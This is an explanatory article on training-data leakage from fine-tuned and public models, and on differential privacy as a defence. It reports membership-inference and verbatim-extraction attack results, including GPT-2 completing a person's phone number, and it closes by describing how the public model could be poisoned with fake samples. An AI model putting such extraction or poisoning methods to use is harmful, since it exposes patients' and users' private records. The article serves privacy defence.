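LoRA adapters leaked less than full fine-tuning in some tests. On chat dialogues, the weaker attack scored 0.94 against full fine-tuning and 0.51 against LoRA, even though Marek and colleagues trained both to a similar error on new text. The stronger attack still scored 0.86 against a LoRA adapter, so LoRA offers some protection but does not guarantee privacy.

### Small hospitals and unusual patients

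A model trained on many patients may memorise little about each one. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, 2026) trained a model on 228,508 patients from the Boston database and added a random letter, A or B, to the end of each record. Nothing in a patient's history predicts the letter, so the model can recover it only if it has memorised it. The AUROC was only 0.549 for patients in the training data, compared with 0.500, or chance, for other patients.

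A model deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients recovered the letters almost perfectly. Many local datasets are about that size. The COVID-19 model in Bedfordshire, for instance, was trained on 705 people. A participant who stops training when the error on held-back records starts to rise should leak much less, but the study didn't test intermediate levels of overfitting.

When a model generates a sensitive diagnosis, it can be hard to tell whether it memorized a patient's record or drew on general medical knowledge. Tonekaboni and colleagues gave a patient-record model partial histories and checked whether it generated sensitive diagnoses. One history included a very low count of one type of immune cell, and the model often generated HIV, as a doctor might suspect. Another described little more than a 48-year-old with a history of falls, yet the model generated alcohol abuse in 31% of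 its continuations. It could have memorized one patient's record or learned a general pattern in emergency departments.

Tonekaboni and colleagues ran a membership test and found no statistically significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data. But an average can hide a few patients at high risk, so they recommend separate checks for people with rare diagnoses and for those over 85, who are easier to identify.

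Text may carry more risk, because it contains names and addresses. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that how often a personal detail appears in the fine-tuning data affects how well a model memorises it. In *Simple Yet Effective* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), five simulated institutions fine-tuned a shared language model on Chinese legal documents through federated learning. Keeping the documents in place clearly did not keep their contents private, because one institution could recover up to 56.6% of the personal details that appeared only in another's data, although the original language models may have seen some of the documents already, since they came from public sources.

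### The people behind the public model

Every participant receives the public model, including any who want to test it for traces of other people's records. Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues concede that their privacy guarantees don't cover the volunteers who supplied its training data. The patients whose records trained the Stanford and Leuven models lack that protection too.

Local fine-tuning does little to stop a public model from revealing its original training data. Marek and colleagues counted the passages from that data that a model could reproduce word for word. After most kinds of fine-tuning, it could often still reproduce more than 460. The most effective method, which trains a set of added inputs called a prefix, reduced the number only to about 430. A participant who shares a personal model may therefore expose the volunteers' data used to train the public model, as well as their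 own.

### Where to add the noise

Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest protecting volunteers with differential privacy. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that the finished model would probably have been much the same without that person. The second number, δ, is a tiny allowance for failure. Some versions protect a single record or passage instead of a whole person. Suppose a result has a 1% probability without someone's data. Leaving δ aside, adding the data can raise this to at most 1.1% if ε is 0.1, and to at most 7.4% if ε is 2. If ε is 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%.

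The usual method caps each person's contribution to every training step and then adds enough random noise to hide a contribution of that size. The noise matters less when more people contribute. A server that averages updates from 10,000 people can add a tenth as much noise to the average as one with 1,000 people and give the same privacy guarantee.

To hide individual records, the coordinator can add noise while training the public model, and a federated server can add it while combining updates. Purely local training needs no noise because it releases nothing. But a participant who wants to publish the personal model has to add noise during local training, where hiding a record reduces accuracy the most because each record is a large share of the data.

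Marek and colleagues repeated their attacks on models fine-tuned with noise. These AUROCs are averages over four methods of fine-tuning:

| Private text | Attacker's comparison model | No noise | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the public data | Trained on similar private text | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Unlike the public data | Public starting model | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Like the public data | Trained on similar private text | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
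| Like the public data | Public starting model | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Even weak noise was enough to stop the attacker who had only the public model. Marek and colleagues also conclude that private text leaks more when it resembles the public data. If so, leakage is higher where a public model tends to be most useful. But when they retrained only the output layer with ε = 8, the stronger attack did better on text unlike the public data (0.87, against 0.70 on similar text).

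The stronger attack's scores at ε = 0.1 look too high. By the inequality above, no attack should average more than about 0.55 at that setting if the records inside and outside the training set are otherwise alike. Perhaps the two sets of text differed in some other way, or choosing the best attack settings afterwards inflated the scores. The table is therefore better evidence that noise reduces the risk than of how much risk remains.

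### Keeping part of the model local

Local training can recover some of the accuracy that the shared model loses to noise, as it did for the Reddit users. In *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning*, Bietti, Wei and colleagues (2022) separate the shared and local parts of the model from the start of training. Each user's model is the sum of two sets of weights, w + θ. Everyone shares w, and the server adds noise to the updates to w. Each user trains θ on their own device without noise and never sends it. In a film recommender, for example, w might capture which films are popular and θ one person's dislike of horror.

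This arrangement protects a user's data even if all the other users pool their data and models, but only while the user keeps the personal model secret. The 2017 scheme depends on the same condition.

The balance between the two parts depends on the amount of local data. Suppose that all N users have the same true weights, which is the best case for sharing, and that each has n examples with noise of variance s². Leaving out constants, the terms to compare in the error bound are:

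- local-only: s²/n
- shared, with privacy noise: s²/(N·n) + P

P is the error that privacy adds. It falls with the square of the number of users and rises as ε gets smaller, but it doesn't fall as each user collects more examples. With s² = 1, N = 1,000 and P = 0.001, the local-only term drops below P at about 1,000 examples per user. With twice as many users, P falls to a quarter and the crossover point rises to about 4,000. Halving ε makes privacy stricter and multiplies P by four, so with the original 1,000 users, training alone becomes worthwhile at about 250 examples per user.

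Bietti and colleagues found a similar pattern when they predicted the tags on questions from 500 users of a programming forum. A mixture of shared and local learning worked best without noise, but mostly local learning worked best once they added enough noise for reasonable privacy. On handwritten digits from 1,000 people with about 100 images each, local-only training did badly, but giving the local part more weight still helped when privacy was strict.

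Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, divide the model differently. The users jointly learn a noisy table that condenses d input features into k more useful ones, and each user privately fits only k weights to the condensed features. For linear regression, and leaving out constants and a factor for how varied the users are, the extra error is

d²k/(N²ε²) + d/(N·n) + k/n.

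With 1,000 features condensed to 10, 100,000 users, 100 examples each and ε = 1, the three terms are 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.1, so privacy adds almost no error compared with having few local examples. According to Snedeker and colleagues, the privacy term in the best earlier method, from 2021, was larger by a factor of roughly d times k, or 10,000 here. The result assumes that one table suits every user. A user unlike the rest could do better training alone, as some of the Reddit users did.

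### Is everything on the web public?

Many researchers train first on public data without noise and add noise only when they fine-tune on sensitive data. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) describes this as a way to keep accuracy losses modest. For photographs in ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues cite a best accuracy of about 39% at ε = 8 without public data, compared with 86.8% at the much stricter ε = 1 after pre-training on four billion web images.

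Some researchers object to calling a public model private after it has been fine-tuned on private data with differential privacy. Their main example is Peter W., a man whose phone number appeared in a report to the government. GPT-2, an early language model trained on web pages, can complete the number. If a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages with strict differential privacy, the new model may still complete it, and the company can only answer that it never promised to protect his data. GPT-2 was also trained on a transcript of a private online conversation whose participants probably didn't know that anyone had published it.

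Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can do further harm with information someone else has already published, because it can spread that information to many new settings. Similarly, someone who compiles scattered personal details and posts them does harm even if each was already online. This seems right, though the harm surely varies, and an encyclopedia article raises fewer problems than a leaked conversation. They recommend using carefully selected sources or getting explicit consent.

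Another remedy is to train the public model itself with differential privacy. Google did this in *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion weights and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Google tested about a million training passages and found none that the model could reproduce, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some. The protection was expensive:

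| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma performs like ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also reports that VaultGemma's writing is less factual, with an average score of 39.5% on science topics against 50.4% for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 uses a newer design and training recipe, so the noise added for privacy may not explain the whole gap.

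The guarantee also covers each passage separately, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times. By the standard rule for groups of records, seven copies raise ε from 2 to 14, which guarantees very little protection. A phone number that appears on hundreds of pages has even weaker protection.

### Do the benchmarks resemble private data?

Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that public pre-training helps as much as the published results suggest. Many tests use ImageNet as the public data and CIFAR-10 as the private data, but all ten CIFAR-10 labels also occur in ImageNet. CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without using the CIFAR-10 training set, so there is hardly anything private left to learn. For text, *SynBench* (2025) similarly found about half of one "private" training set in a public web collection.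 The same criticism applies to the 2017 topic-model test that took both its public and its private documents from NIPS.

Truly sensitive data may have few counterparts on the web, in which case a public model might help much less. Tramèr and colleagues ask for tests on medical records and other realistic data. Berrada and others got good results on chest X-rays with public pre-training and private fine-tuning. In a later version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues call this work encouraging but point out that it doesn't include a model trained privately from scratch, so it can't show how much the public data contributed.

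Thaker, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, supply that baseline. They chose three image collections on which CLIP does poorly as is, one of lymph-node tissue that may contain tumours and two of satellite pictures. These are the accuracies without noise, in per cent:

| Dataset | As-is | From scratch | New output layer only | All weights fine-tuned |
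|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detection (PCam) | 51.2 | 78.2 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| Satellite images, 62 labels (fMoW) | 1.6 | 19.7 | 42.1 | 58.2 |
| Satellite images, 45 labels (RESISC45) | 56.3 | 41.9 | 91.7 | 93.6 |

With strict differential privacy, the accuracy of models trained from scratch fell to around 10% on both satellite collections. Starting from the public model raised accuracy by up to 67%. Training only the output layer now beat full fine-tuning on all three datasets, by more than 50% on RESISC45. Differential privacy adds noise to every weight being trained, and the output layers had at most about 32,000 weights, compared with many millions in the whole network. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023) also looks for a cause specific to private training, because public data help private training much more than ordinary training.

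These results partly answer the objection. Thaker and colleagues show that a public model can be useless as is on unfamiliar data and still supply features that make private training possible. But satellite pictures are not especially sensitive, and on the one medical dataset, starting from the public model added at most about 4% under differential privacy. It is therefore still unclear how much public features help with the medical data that most need protection.

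### Where the starting model came from

Participants also have to trust whoever made the public model. Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues warn that malicious volunteers could corrupt it with fake training samples before the coordinator distributes it. Tampering with the public model can also make a participant's local data easier to recover from the personal model.

A digital signature lets a phone check that the file it received is the one the coordinator released. This matters in the 2017 scheme, where a phone can download the weights from other phones. But a signature can't show that the volunteers' data were sound or that the coordinator is honest. A published account of the training data helps only if somebody can check it against the model, and tests of the finished weights can miss problems they weren't designed to find. A participant who can't resolve these doubts has more reason to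 keep the personal model, and its answers, on their own device.
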